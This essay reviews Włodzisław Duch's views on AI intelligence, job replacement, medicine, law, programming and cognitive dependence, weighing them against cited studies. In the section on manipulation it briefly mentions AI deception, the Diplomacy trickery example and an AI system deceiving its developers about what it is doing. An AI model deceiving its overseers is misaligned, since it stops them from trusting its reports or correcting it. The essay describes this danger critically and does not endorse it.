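# Włodzisław Duch on AI, work, education and the human mind

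## Who Duch is and why he thinks AI already outperforms people

Włodzisław Duch, born in 1954, is a Polish physicist, cognitive scientist and neuroinformatician (someone who uses computing to study the brain) at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. He began as a theorist, and his short CV, *Włodzisław Duch*, lists a doctorate in quantum chemistry in 1980, two postdoctoral years in Los Angeles and a higher doctorate in applied mathematics in 1987. He moved into AI and cognitive science in 1990, according to an author's note in his *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). He became a professor in 1997, according to a profile on the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI) site, also titled *Włodzisław Duch*.

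Duch works in computational intelligence, which uses methods such as neural networks to tackle problems that have no efficient step-by-step solution. A neural network is a program made of many simple linked units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the links, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. According to the Polish Academy of Sciences (PAN) profile *Prof. dr hab. Włodzisław Duch* (2026), he heads the university's Neurocognitive Laboratory, worked for years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and served two terms as president of the European Neural Networks Society. He was Poland's deputy minister for science and higher education in 2014–15.

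He also lectures often to lawyers, psychologists, teachers, state agencies and companies. Duch's homepage links to slides and recordings going back many years, and the slides are the fullest dated record of his views. They are easy to misread, because one slide may hold a claim of his, a result from somebody else's paper and a joke, with little to separate them. In the slides for *Artificial intelligence and the future of science* (2025), a talk he gave in Warsaw that December, he describes understanding as the compression of complexity into coherent patterns. About seventy slides later, almost the same description appears among quotations from a commentary on a *New Yorker* article. It is hard to tell whether he took it from there.

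Duch's signed writing, including his lecture abstracts, is more reliable evidence of his views than press reports, which tend to give a sentence or two without context. The White Paper on AI in Polish schools has fourteen authors, so it is evidence of what Duch was willing to sign, which may differ from what he would have written alone.

### A definition built on problems

In spring 2024 Duch spoke in Gdańsk on how to use AI intelligently. The slides, *Jak w inteligentny sposób wykorzystać sztuczną inteligencję?* (2024), define AI as the field of science that solves problems for which we have no efficient algorithms. An algorithm is a fixed list of steps, and an efficient one, such as long division, finishes in a reasonable time. Chess has no efficient algorithm because, although a program could in principle follow every line of play to the end, there are far too many lines for any computer.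 Recognising a face is hard because nobody knows how to write down the rules. Duch argues that people can simply write a program when a good algorithm exists, but that solving a problem without one requires intelligence.

This definition describes the problem and leaves open what solves it, so Duch can treat brains and computers as doing the same kind of work. On his account, both compute, and both are intelligent if they can solve problems that have no available recipe. In the Warsaw slides, Duch says that AI does this with hardware and humans with "wetware", and that humans are megalomaniacs who believe there is magic in theirs.

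In *What is Computational Intelligence and where is it going?* (2007), Duch already defined his field, computational intelligence, as the study of problems that have no effective algorithms. He treated AI as the part of the field concerned with higher mental functions, and placed perception and control outside that part.

A trained neural network is an algorithm in the strict sense, because a computer runs it step by step. But Duch's hard problems have no known procedure that guarantees the right answer in reasonable time, and chess programs and human players both play without one.

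Duch puts the European Union's definition of AI next to his own and follows it with one word, "Termostat?" The EU text, as he quotes it, describes a system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the physical or virtual world. A thermostat takes in a temperature, acts by itself and changes the room. It doesn't adapt, but the definition doesn't require that. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on the word "infers", and comparing two numbers by a fixed rule is probably not inference on any ordinary reading. The joke works better as a complaint about vagueness than as a legal argument.

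Duch's definition excludes thermostats because a one-line program can do their job. But the definition would work poorly as a law, because an inspector can examine what a product does but can't easily establish whether an efficient algorithm exists for its task.

### The argument from performance

If intelligence is the ability to solve such problems, we can tell who has it by looking at results. Duch applies this rule even to philosophy. In *Sztuczna Inteligencja Tendencje 2025*, his slides on AI trends, he reports an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained the language model GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, then asked 425 people to pick Dennett's answer out of five. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Ordinary participants chose correctly 24% of the time,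 and 25 experts on Dennett's work did so 51% of the time. Duch concludes that if Dennett is intelligent, GPT-3 must be too.

That conclusion is too hasty. The experts did two and a half times better than chance, so knowledgeable readers could often see differences between the answers. The model was also trained on Dennett's books, so its answers drew on his own work. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate Dennett convincingly for a general audience, but not that it could do what Dennett did.

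Duch's next premise is that machines have overtaken people in one field after another. He lists examples in the Gdańsk slides, under a heading where he claims that AI already works better than people. The list starts with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and continues with Go (2016), strategy games, face and image recognition, the quiz program Watson (2011), ChatGPT (2022), and AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of about 220 million proteins.

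Duch's favourite example is Go. AlphaGo Zero learned the game by playing against copies of itself, without studying human games. Duch remarks that human knowledge only got in the way. The program combined a search through possible moves with a neural network that estimated which were worth searching. Duch gives it an Elo rating of 5185, against 3864 for the best human. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so this gap of 1,321 points means odds of about 2,000 to one.

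Some entries on the list don't show AI beating people. The alternative to AlphaFold was laboratory experiments, since no human could work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence. The list also includes Boston Dynamics robots that perform parkour, and it isn't obvious which people they outperform. But the main examples are sound, and by 2022 the list includes systems of a new kind.

These are large language models, which engineers train to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, adjusting the model's parameters (the numerical strengths of its internal links) whenever it predicts badly. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and uses the other words in a passage to determine what each word means there. This one training task gives the model the ability to answer questions, translate and program. Generative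 AI is the wider family of systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request.

Duch infers from AI's record that any remaining human lead is temporary. In spring 2024 he said people were still slightly better at planning, mathematics and complex problems, but wondered if this would be true for only another year or two. He expects the same trend to continue, with AI moving from advising people to replacing them.

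By November 2026, Duch was putting the turning point much earlier. On the Polish programme *Teraz WP*, the journalist Patrycjusz Wyżga asked him and Remigiusz Kinas, an AI expert, whether AI now exceeds the limits of the human mind. Duch replied that it had already done so in Kasparov's time, as quoted in WP Tech's *Przekracza granice ludzkiego umysłu?* (2026). He said that chess used to be the measure of intelligence, and that Kasparov lost to a machine slower than Duch's phone.

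Duch takes that defeat as evidence that the machine had something that deserves the name of intelligence, rather than that chess had been a bad measure all along. In the abstract of his March 2026 lecture, *Czego możemy się nauczyć o mózgu z modeli AI*, he argues that the brain is extraordinarily complex because it has to keep us alive, and that a mind doesn't require that complexity. He writes that we have known this since programs surpassed people at chess and Go and then mastered language. Language is much stronger evidence for his claim than the games are. Deep Blue showed that playing superb chess doesn't require a brain's complexity, but a mind does much more than play chess, and in his own Warsaw slides Duch labels programs that work by search and rules of thumb "supercalculator".

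### Counting connections

Duch also compares the human brain and large language models by size. According to the Gdańsk slides, the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, while large language models had about 10¹² parameters. Duch treats a parameter as the counterpart of a connection, which makes the brain a hundred times larger. Between six and seven doublings in model size would close the gap. He writes that models will soon reach that size, and asks whether that would be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the whole range of human mental tasks.

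He leaves the question open, and the numbers don't settle it. Duch's *Zrozumieć, jak działa mózg. Największe wyzwanie nauki* (2024), slides for a lecture at the Nencki Institute that May, repeats the figure of 10¹⁴ connections on one slide but gives 10¹⁵ on another. The higher figure makes the gap a thousandfold, or ten doublings. The slide with that figure also lists about 10¹² connections for a mouse. A leading language model of 2024 was therefore on a level with a mouse in number of connections, although it could write computer programs and a mouse can't.

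Parameters and synapses are hard to compare because they are different kinds of unit. A parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed once training ends. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, is living tissue whose strength changes as the brain uses it and whose effect depends on timing and chemistry. Money.pl's *W tym ludzki mózg góruje nad AI* (2026) includes a related objection, that today's AI cannot modify the physical material it runs on. Duch's Warsaw slides describe several agents that rewrite their own code, but these change only the software, not the chip.

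All this suggests that 10¹² parameters may be worth less than 10¹² synapses. But Duch later argues that if the brain's complexity mostly serves to sustain life, a machine may need far fewer connections than a brain to do the same thinking, in which case 10¹⁴ was never the right target. His Warsaw slides give the example of a network with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The brain has roughly 370,000 times as many connections, although it also has to do much more than play chess.

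Duch also compares how brains and AI systems are organised, which is more useful than the count. The brain has specialised areas for functions such as movement, perception, attention, memory and emotion. He points out that language models can call on thousands of "plug-ins", separate programs that each perform a particular function. A model on its own works by association, and he told the Nencki audience that it confabulates and needs logical filtering. An agent is an AI system that also plans, uses tools and carries out several steps towards a goal by itself, often with other agents checking its work.

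Combining a language model with other programs or agents can greatly improve its results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Duch reports 96.3% for a team of agents using GPT-4 and 95.1% for the older, weaker GPT-3.5 with a program that checks each step, so the added program almost made up for a generation of models. The analogy between plug-ins and brain areas is loose, though, because brain areas develop together over years and coordinate within milliseconds, whereas a plug-in is a separate program that receives a request and sends back an answer.

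### Does the human lead last?

The obvious objection to Duch's list is that winning at a bounded task doesn't show general competence. Chess has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and the result is always clear. Go is the same, and a program can also practise it against itself millions of times. Deep Blue could only play chess. A list of such victories combines the achievements of many machines, none of which could do another's job, and compares the total with people, who can each learn a bit of everything.

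This objection was close to decisive before 2022, but it is much weaker now because a single language model can answer questions in law, chemistry and programming. Models' abilities are still uneven. *AI poza granicami ludzkiego umysłu* (2026), WP Tech's announcement of the November debate, notes that the models that help solve old mathematical puzzles can still get trivial logic problems wrong, though it gives no examples.

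Duch's slides track AI's progress on complex problems, one of the three areas where he had still seen a human lead. GPQA is a set of 448 very hard science questions. Skilled people from outside the relevant field get 34% right, even with half an hour on the web. In a May 2024 talk, Duch reported scores of 60–80% for experts in the field, 50–60% for the model Claude 3 Opus and under 40% for GPT-4. Two years later, in his talk *AI in Science, Medicine and Society* (2026), the best score was 95.5%. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved all twelve problems from the finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human teams solved eleven.

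Planning is harder to score. The closest measure in Duch's Warsaw slides comes from the research organisation METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks take humans. GPT-5 could complete tasks of a few hours, and that length had been doubling in less than seven months. This is fast progress on tasks that require planning, but they also require many other skills.

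Duch's two-year estimate was about right for mathematics. In December 2025 he still listed "superhard" mathematics among the few tests that AI had not mastered. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had guessed that the number of pairs of points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Mathematicians had worked on this open problem for eighty years, and nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

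His longer forecasts have a more mixed record. In 2000 he predicted that during the 2020s a computer costing $1,000 would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and so match a brain. When he showed his predictions again at the Nencki Institute, he noted that Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, performs 50 trillion, a twentieth of that. But he also correctly predicted computer artists and emotional bonds between people and avatars.

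A mathematical proof can be checked, as can the result of a chess game, so a model can learn from a clear signal in both fields. In the Warsaw slides, Duch asks whether the method behind AlphaGo Zero will carry over to other domains, and points to training on answers that a computer can verify. His list of AI victories is a much weaker guide to what comes next where no such check exists, as in raising a child or judging what a patient can bear to hear.

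## Work: from advising people to replacing them

Duch makes his main forecast about work in one sentence near the end of his Gdańsk slides from spring 2024. He writes that within a few years AI systems will be more intelligent than their users in many respects, and that they will first advise people and finally replace them. On the same slide he lists fields that can use language models: law, education, medicine, administration, services, marketing, business and science. "Within a few years" clearly applies to the systems' intelligence, but the Polish leaves it unclear whether it also applies to the replacement, which makes that half of the forecast hard to test.

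The public record otherwise contains little about Duch's views on jobs. The Gdańsk slides contain no estimate of jobs lost and no remedy, such as shorter hours, a basic income or retraining. Their only employment figure is for jobs that AI creates, with AI-related posts making up 2.0% of American job offers in 2022. In his 2025 slides on AI trends, Duch adds customer service, where he expects smartphones to settle everything among themselves.

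Elsewhere he writes more about whole fields than about the people who work in them. In his 2023 paper on the humanities, Duch argues that their core subjects may lose importance and that the field has to adapt. In May 2026 he asked how long science could stay relevant without strong support from AI agents, which implies that some scientists would still be working with that support. On *Teraz WP* that November, he said that a fairly decent humanoid robot costs a dozen or so thousand dollars and that prices will fall, according to WP Tech's *Roboty będą tanieć. Ekspert nie ma wątpliwości* (2026). Cheap robots could extend his forecast from office work to manual work, but the problem he raised was that they may make people lazy at home.

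In his slides, Duch also calls AI a partner that helps humans, when discussing AlphaChip, a Google system that designs the layout of computer chips. He ends the Gdańsk talk with advice to learn to think and to "grow" many artificial brains as helpers. He doesn't explain what would lead AI to replace people instead of helping them.

### What "replacing" can cover

Replacement can mean three things. AI can automate a task, as when a program searches old court rulings and the lawyer who used to do it spends the time on something else. An employer can dismiss a worker because AI now does enough of the job. Or an employer can decide not to hire somebody it would otherwise have hired, so there is one job fewer although nobody is dismissed. Researchers can show in an experiment that AI can automate a task, but we can learn little about employment from this. A decision not to hire is much harder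 to detect, because the person who would have been hired never appears in the firm's records.

Estimates of "exposure" to AI mostly concern tasks. *AI na polskim rynku pracy* (2024), a report from the Polish Economic Institute (PIE), counts 2.16 million women and 1.53 million men in Poland working in the occupations most exposed to change from AI. Specialists dominate the twenty most exposed groups, which include lawyers and people in finance. PIE expects AI to simplify some tasks and eliminate others, make some workers more productive, and push almost everyone to learn new skills or retrain. The total of 3.69 million is therefore the number of people whose work AI may change, and many of them could keep their jobs.

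### Medicine

In his 2018 memo on a Polish AI programme, *Uwagi do strategicznego programu sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce*, Duch recalls that the first advisory systems appeared between 1960 and 1980, and that doctors, chemists and geologists helped develop them. All three professions still exist, so advisory systems don't automatically replace the people they advise. But classical AI relied on logic and symbolic reasoning, and its advisory systems were narrow. Duch expects people to be replaced by systems that are better than them in many respects at once.

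His main medical example is AMIE, a language model that a Google team adapted for diagnostic conversations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu and colleagues, January 2024) describes a blind comparison of AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. In each of 149 scenarios, an actor playing the patient had two typed chats, one with AMIE and one with one of the doctors, without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors rated the consultations on 32 scales, covering things such as the medical history and the plan of action, and the actors rated them on 26, covering things such as trust and empathy. AMIE did better on 28 of the specialists' scales and 24 of the actors', and its diagnoses were more accurate.

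Duch presents all these scales as measures of diagnostic accuracy, but the patients' ratings can't measure it, because patients can't judge whether a diagnosis is right. Duch himself lists trust and empathy among those ratings.

The result is still impressive, but the setting favoured AMIE. Language models are built for typed chat, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge is unfamiliar to doctors. Neither AMIE nor the doctors could physically examine the actors playing the patients. The actors worked from prepared cases, whereas real patients forget symptoms and often have several problems at once.

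Duch also cites a 2023 comparison by Ayers and colleagues of how doctors and a chatbot answered patients' questions on a public social media forum. Raters found the chatbot's answers much better and more empathetic, which Duch attributes to their being longer and easier to understand. Such answers help patients, but ratings of this kind may partly reward length, and a doctor with more time could write longer answers too. The comparison may therefore reflect doctors' workload as much as their ability.

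A Swedish breast screening trial is a better test of AI in the clinic. Two radiologists normally read each scan in Sweden. The trial randomised about 106,000 women, and in one group software scored the scans for risk. Most of that group's scans then went to one radiologist, and only the riskiest went to two. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and the rate of false alarms was no higher. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading work, according to a January 2026 ecancer report.

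AI automated much of the second reading, and patients got better screening. The effect on radiologists' jobs depends on how hospitals use the saved time. With 44% less reading per woman, the same staff could read about 79% more scans, or fewer staff could read the same number. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job.

The most important comparison for Duch's forecast is between AI alone and AI working with a doctor. If doctors catch the program's mistakes, there is a medical reason to keep them, and the advice stage could last a long time. If they mostly overrule good advice, keeping them in charge makes care worse. We can't learn which is true from either study, because AMIE competed with unaided doctors and the Swedish software always worked with a radiologist.

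### Law

Duch's legal examples are commercial products, and he gives no experiment comparable to AMIE's. He writes that ChatPDF, a program that answers questions about documents, will learn all the regulations and answer any question precisely. Harvey is building a platform for professional services on Microsoft's cloud, and the consultancy PwC works with both Harvey and OpenAI. In February 2024 PwC's British firm presented an assistant that analyses tax cases for its own tax specialists. Casetext finds relevant rulings, statutes and regulations, and connects to the Canadian platform Clio so lawyers can save the results with the case. CoCounsel, from Casetext and OpenAI, is a general legal assistant that runs on dedicated GPT-4 servers. Duch calls it competent, reliable and secure, which sounds like the vendor's description, and he reports no error rate.

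His 2025 slides suggest why ChatPDF might not answer every question precisely. Language models can accept very long documents, even many volumes of case files, but they tend to miss material in the middle. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program indexes every paragraph, finds the ones closest to the question and gives only those to the model. The model is then less likely to invent an answer because it has the relevant text. But if the search misses an important ruling, the model may still give a fluent answer, and somebody who knows the law has to notice the omission.

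All of these tools leave a lawyer in charge, so they belong to the advice stage. But they do the searching and reading that firms traditionally give to junior lawyers, so a firm could recruit fewer trainees without dismissing any of its lawyers. This seems a more likely route from advice to replacement than mass dismissals, though Duch doesn't discuss it.

### Programming

Duch comes closest to describing how the advice stage might end when he discusses programming. A language model that answers in one go writes a whole program without running or revising it. An agent plans the work, tests its code and uses any errors to improve the next attempt. Duch cites a March 2024 talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng for the claim that agents using GPT-3.5 do much better than the stronger GPT-4 does when it answers in one go.

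When a model only suggests code, a programmer has to run it and work out what went wrong. An agent takes over much of that checking, and with it part of the programmer's job. In AutoDev, a Microsoft system from March 2024 that Duch describes, the developer sets the goals, and a team of agents coordinated by another program does the work in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for safe testing).

The evidence in his slides is narrower than this suggests. The agents' high scores come from HumanEval, where some problems are on the level of simple job interview questions. Such problems state clearly what the program should do, whereas customers often don't know what they want until they see a first version. In another example, Duch asked AgentGPT, a system that sets its own subtasks, to find support for the idea that people learn about the world by reading. Its plan listed the same literature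 search twice and included a new scientific study of reading and creativity, which a web program could not carry out.

Agents have improved enormously since then, but writing code is only part of the work behind a finished program, so even a huge improvement in coding can have a modest effect on how much software a team releases. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 40% of the work and agents make it three times as fast. The whole job then takes about 73% of the original time, so a team could release about 36% more software. Even instant coding would raise releases by no more than about 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before. Still, with coding three times as fast, a firm that wanted no more software than before could manage with about a quarter fewer hours.

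Duch could reply that agents will next learn the remaining work, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. That may be true of reviewing code, but deciding what to build is harder to automate in the same way because there is no test for whether people will want the product.

### From better advice to fewer jobs

Duch's examples concern how well AI does a task, and none of them measures employment. If employers replace people mostly by not hiring them, as seems likely in law, recruitment of beginners would be a better guide than layoffs to how far his forecast has come true. But hiring also depends on interest rates and the state of the economy, so a drop wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

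One argument for Duch's forecast is that AI's abilities have grown about as fast as he expected. Another is that AI may learn to do the checks that now keep people employed. Once a manager notices that staff approve nearly everything the AI proposes, paying them to approve it becomes hard to justify, and a competitor that stops paying for approval can charge less. Employers can also replace people by not hiring, which requires no confrontation, so replacement could become widespread before it became a political issue.

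However, even when a program works, hospitals and law firms still have to reorganise to use it, and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. Patients can sue hospitals, and courts can punish lawyers. As long as the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility, AI can't replace everyone in these professions. But one person can sign off a great deal of work, so liability protects the profession itself much better than the number of people in it.

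The mathematician Grzegorz Gancarzewicz, of the Cracow University of Technology, sees no danger of AI replacing people in the next few years, according to Radio Kielce's *Nie ma w najbliższych latach zagrożenia, że sztuczna inteligencja zastąpi człowieka*. He thinks AI may sometimes increase the need for workers, and that the state bears much of the responsibility for preventing AI from replacing them.

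Whether AI creates enough extra demand will vary between professions. If it halves the hours that a legal case takes, lawyers need twice as many cases to keep the same amount of work. That is conceivable, because lower prices could bring in people who can't afford a lawyer now. A similar increase is much less likely in breast screening, because the number of scans depends mainly on how many women the programme invites. Demand for software looks like it could grow much further, but cheaper code doesn't guarantee more users, because people have only so much time for new programs.

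## Everyday dependence on machines and its effect on thinking

In his 2025 slides on AI trends, Duch summarises a list of eight dangers from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. One of them, which the Center calls enfeeblement, could affect people whether or not they keep their jobs. Duch's own explanation of the term is that people lose their abilities and self-reliance by depending completely on caretaking machines, with "GPS for everything".

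Satellite navigation illustrates this worry well because it gives help one step at a time. A driver using GPS only needs to know the next turn and doesn't have to understand the route before setting off, as a driver with a paper map does. GPS for everything would supply the next step in cooking a meal, settling an argument or choosing a career. People might manage well for years without understanding what they were doing, and realize this only when the help stopped.

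Duch sometimes describes such a future cheerfully. On a slide in his Nencki lecture, he imagined people in 2030 looking back on the strange times when they had to count, write, take notes by hand and know foreign languages. The slide is partly a joke, but it includes a serious prediction that systems such as the AI Pin, a wearable assistant, will know us and advise us better than a psychologist. The AI Pin's maker, Humane, shut down the service in February 2025.

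### Four kinds of dependence

A person who depends on a machine may hand it a mental task, such as remembering or finding the way. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. It is often harmless and can free attention for something more important. But the person may also lose a skill through lack of practice, lose the wish to think, or be steered by whoever controls the machine.

Drivers who use satellite navigation let the device choose the route, and there is some evidence that this weakens their own ability to navigate. For a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and the heavier users' spatial memory had declined more. This makes it less likely that the link exists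 only because people with poor spatial memory use GPS more, but 13 people is a very small sample.

A driver may also keep the ability to find the way but stop bothering to notice landmarks, which is closer to losing the wish to think. Influence by the app's owner is a smaller problem with navigation. The owner could send traffic past a business that pays for it, but drivers still choose where they are going.

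Writing with a chatbot carries more risk. Using it to check spelling offloads very little, but asking it for a draft offloads the choice of what to argue, and many people only discover what they think by trying to write it down. Someone who always starts from a machine's draft gets little practice at building an argument and may stop seeing the point of doing so.

A chatbot can also influence the writer's opinions. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this with 1,506 people, who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people moved towards that side in their writing and in a survey soon afterwards. The change may not have lasted, but people use writing assistants repeatedly.

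### Does using AI weaken critical thinking?

For *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media, and interviewed 50 of them. The 23 questions, most answered on a scale from 1 to 6, covered their use of AI, their use of digital devices for remembering and solving problems, and their critical thinking. People who used AI more also relied more on devices for these tasks and scored lower on critical thinking. Those aged 17 to 25 used AI the most and had the lowest scores.

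Gerlich then estimated that offloading accounted for about 60% of the link between AI use and critical thinking (−0.25 of a total effect of −0.42). Gerlich concludes that people who rely on AI practise analysis less and so get worse at it.

The numbers are less reliable than this suggests. Gerlich gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, which would mean that AI use accounts for about 24% or 46% of the variation in critical thinking scores. The weaker correlation is more plausible, because Gerlich's regression, which combines AI use with other predictors, accounts for only 24.4%. A more flexible model accounted for 37%, but only about 12% when Gerlich tested it on data not used to fit it.

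The tables have other problems. One table that Gerlich presents as comparing critical thinking across levels of AI use lists only education, gender, occupation and age. In a *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another and wrote that the conclusions were unaffected. The corrected paper still contains the two different correlations.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that AI weakens thinking. People may use AI more because they already dislike hard thinking. Age could also explain the pattern, if younger people use AI more and have had less practice at weighing evidence. Gerlich measured everyone only once, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

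The calculation about offloading doesn't solve this, because it assumes that AI use comes first and weaker thinking last. AI use and offloading correlate at 0.89 in one table, so the questions about them may mostly measure the same habit. 48% of the participants had doctorates, which makes it hard to apply the results to the general public.

Some interview participants described more than offloading. One said that the more they used AI, the less they felt the need to solve problems alone. Another wondered whether AI was nudging them towards decisions they wouldn't normally make. These are only impressions, but they match the loss of the wish to think and the fear of being steered.

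Researchers can test whether AI use affects thinking by assigning some people to use it and others not to. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT did this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools over three sessions, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked, was strongest in the people who wrote unaided and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

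This is good evidence that people offloaded work during the task, but much weaker evidence that they lost an ability, because anyone who does less of the work will probably show less brain activity linked to it, and people remember little of what they didn't write. To look for a lasting effect, the researchers brought back 18 participants and swapped their conditions. Former ChatGPT users who now wrote unaided showed less brain connectivity than the unaided group had by its third session.

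But the unaided group had practised writing without help three times, unlike the former ChatGPT users. The difference may come from missed practice rather than damage to the brain. That is still a reason for concern, because people who offload a task for years could lose the skill through lack of practice.

### Manipulation and faked media

Duch presents the Center's list of dangers twice in the trends slides, with a different seventh danger each time. On one slide it is manipulation, which he says becomes possible once AI understands human psychology. On the next it has the English heading "Deception", and his example is trickery in the board game Diplomacy. Manipulation, as Duch describes it, works through a person's own fears and wishes, whereas an AI system could deceive its developers about what it is doing without knowing anything about their characters.

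Duch develops the point in his 2023 article on the humanities, which the journal *Er(r)go* printed in 2024. He argues that AI will make people easy to manipulate because it can understand psychology, recognise personality and act by itself online. He cites research in which AI inferred people's personalities from their online activity and photographs more accurately than other people could. This supports only part of his claim, because knowing that somebody is anxious helps a manipulator choose a message but doesn't guarantee that the message will work.

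People also tell chatbots a lot about themselves. In his slides on trends, Duch cites an April 2025 *Harvard Business Review* ranking that put therapy first among the uses of AI, with "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" new in the top five. The ranking drew on online forum posts, so it better reflects which uses people discuss than how often they use AI for them. Still, people who ask a chatbot about their purpose in life give its owner more influence over them than a navigation app has.

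Faked media are a cruder way to steer people. In Gdańsk in 2024, Duch showed OpenAI's video generator Sora, asked whether seeing is still believing, and advised a return to proven sources of information. This is sensible advice, because asking who published a picture and how they got it remains useful even as better generators make looking for flaws less useful.

One of Duch's own examples shows the limits of this advice. Under weapons, he mentions a June 2023 story about an AI-controlled drone that "killed" its human operator in a simulated US Air Force test. He labels it "fake?" on one slide and "fake" on the next. The officer who told the story later said it was a thought experiment. The story spread without a faked video because a real officer told it and news outlets repeated it, so a reader who trusted only established sources could easily have believed it for a day or two.

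Checking also takes patience, which Duch thinks is scarce. In the *Er(r)go* article, he complains that multitasking and constant distraction leave little time to explore a subject, that children read abridged books to pass exams, and that scientists judge papers by their abstracts. He gives no figures for these claims. His complaint is more about the internet and schools than about AI, though a chatbot that summarises everything could make these habits worse.

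### The "Techno-Sapiens" argument

At the Nencki Institute, Duch defined "Techno-Sapiens" as a person plus their personal AI. Three days later he ended the Gdańsk talk with a slide of the same name on what the person has to contribute.

Duch distinguishes information from knowledge, and knowledge from wisdom. A train timetable is information, understanding why one late train delays twenty others is knowledge, and deciding whether the journey is worth making takes some wisdom. He says that to search, you first have to find, meaning that people must already know what is worth asking and have passions of their own. They must also understand the answers, judge them critically and tell opinions from facts. Someone who can't do these things gains little from access to all of humanity's knowledge and can only accept the answer and act on it, which is why Duch warns that we could become automata.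 He wants people to use AI without letting themselves be used, and thinks this requires education in concentration and attention.

The word "automata" fits Duch's account of the brain. In the Nencki lecture, he says that perception, memory, association and emotional reactions come without effort, while critical analysis and reflection have to be taught. A person who only remembers and associates has much the same weakness as a language model on its own, so if the two work together, neither catches the mistakes.

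Duch's argument is least convincing where it requires people to understand a subject before they can ask a good question about it. In his slides on trends, Duch recommends InfraNodus, a program that maps the topics in a text, finds gaps between them and uses GPT to suggest questions that would connect them. A beginner can also ask a chatbot to explain the basic terms, and then ask a better question. Machines can supply some of the understanding that a good question needs. It is harder to see how they could supply the passion, because a person who doesn't care about the subject won't start the conversation. This makes losing the wish to think a more serious danger in Duch's argument than not knowing what to ask.

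There is also a tension with the *Er(r)go* article, where Duch writes that complex reasoning is "better left to the AI systems". He expects people to ask programs for precise answers, arguments and explanations instead of connecting pieces of information themselves. But judging an argument critically is a kind of reasoning, and people who leave all complex reasoning to AI will get worse at judging arguments.

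Duch's best defence is that nobody can hold more than a few things in mind at once or read more than a tiny part of what exists on any subject. When AI combines ten thousand papers, no human skill is lost, because no human could have done that. This defence doesn't cover a school essay or a short contract, which people can reason through themselves and need to practise on to be able to check anything harder.

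### Machines that train the mind

Duch also hopes that technology can make minds stronger. In his 2018 memo, he proposes a national mission to use AI to support human development from birth to death, in all aspects of life. This sounds much like the caretaking machines he later warns about. The difference would have to lie in what the machines do for people. He gives several examples of neurocognitive technology in the memo, meaning tools that measure or influence brain activity to diagnose, treat or train mental abilities.

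Duch describes neurofeedback, in which a device measures a person's brain activity and feeds it back to them as they work. He writes that this helps people find suspicious objects in images, because the brain may react to something before the person consciously notices it. He also describes brain stimulation with weak currents or magnetic pulses. His example is an American army training system that records which brain areas are active in an expert and then stimulates the same areas in a student. He reports that magnetic stimulation can improve working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them.

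Most of these are other people's projects. The English adaptation of Duch's memo, *Good education is key to the success of every strategy*, includes the line "We are also working on memory implants", but in the Polish original he says only that such work exists. The original is more reliable here, and in the Nencki slides he credits the implant research to others.

Duch's laboratory designed a smart cradle and "cognitive toys" that would monitor babies, detect problems early and guide their development. They would train babies to hear the sounds of any language and develop their working memory through small challenges with rewards. The design won four gold medals at invention fairs, but Duch describes most of its benefits in the future tense and reports no trial with children. The products he says had reached users were tests and therapeutic games for dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers,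 from the laboratory's spin-off company Neurodio.

Alter Ego, a project for people with dementia, was at an earlier stage, and Duch doesn't list it among the finished projects. It would collect a person's memories, ask about family relationships, and show photographs and films while reminding the person who was in them. Duch expected this to help people keep their sense of self and stay in contact with their families longer. He wrote that the projects in this part of the memo were over ten years old and had met with little understanding, and that only the new laboratory had made some of them possible.

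Whether such aids create dependence of their own depends largely on whether their benefits last after people stop using them. Neurodio's games, for example, have built a skill if children who played them do better at arithmetic on paper. Users depend on brain stimulation if it helps only while the current is on. Duch gives no follow-up results of this kind for his own projects.

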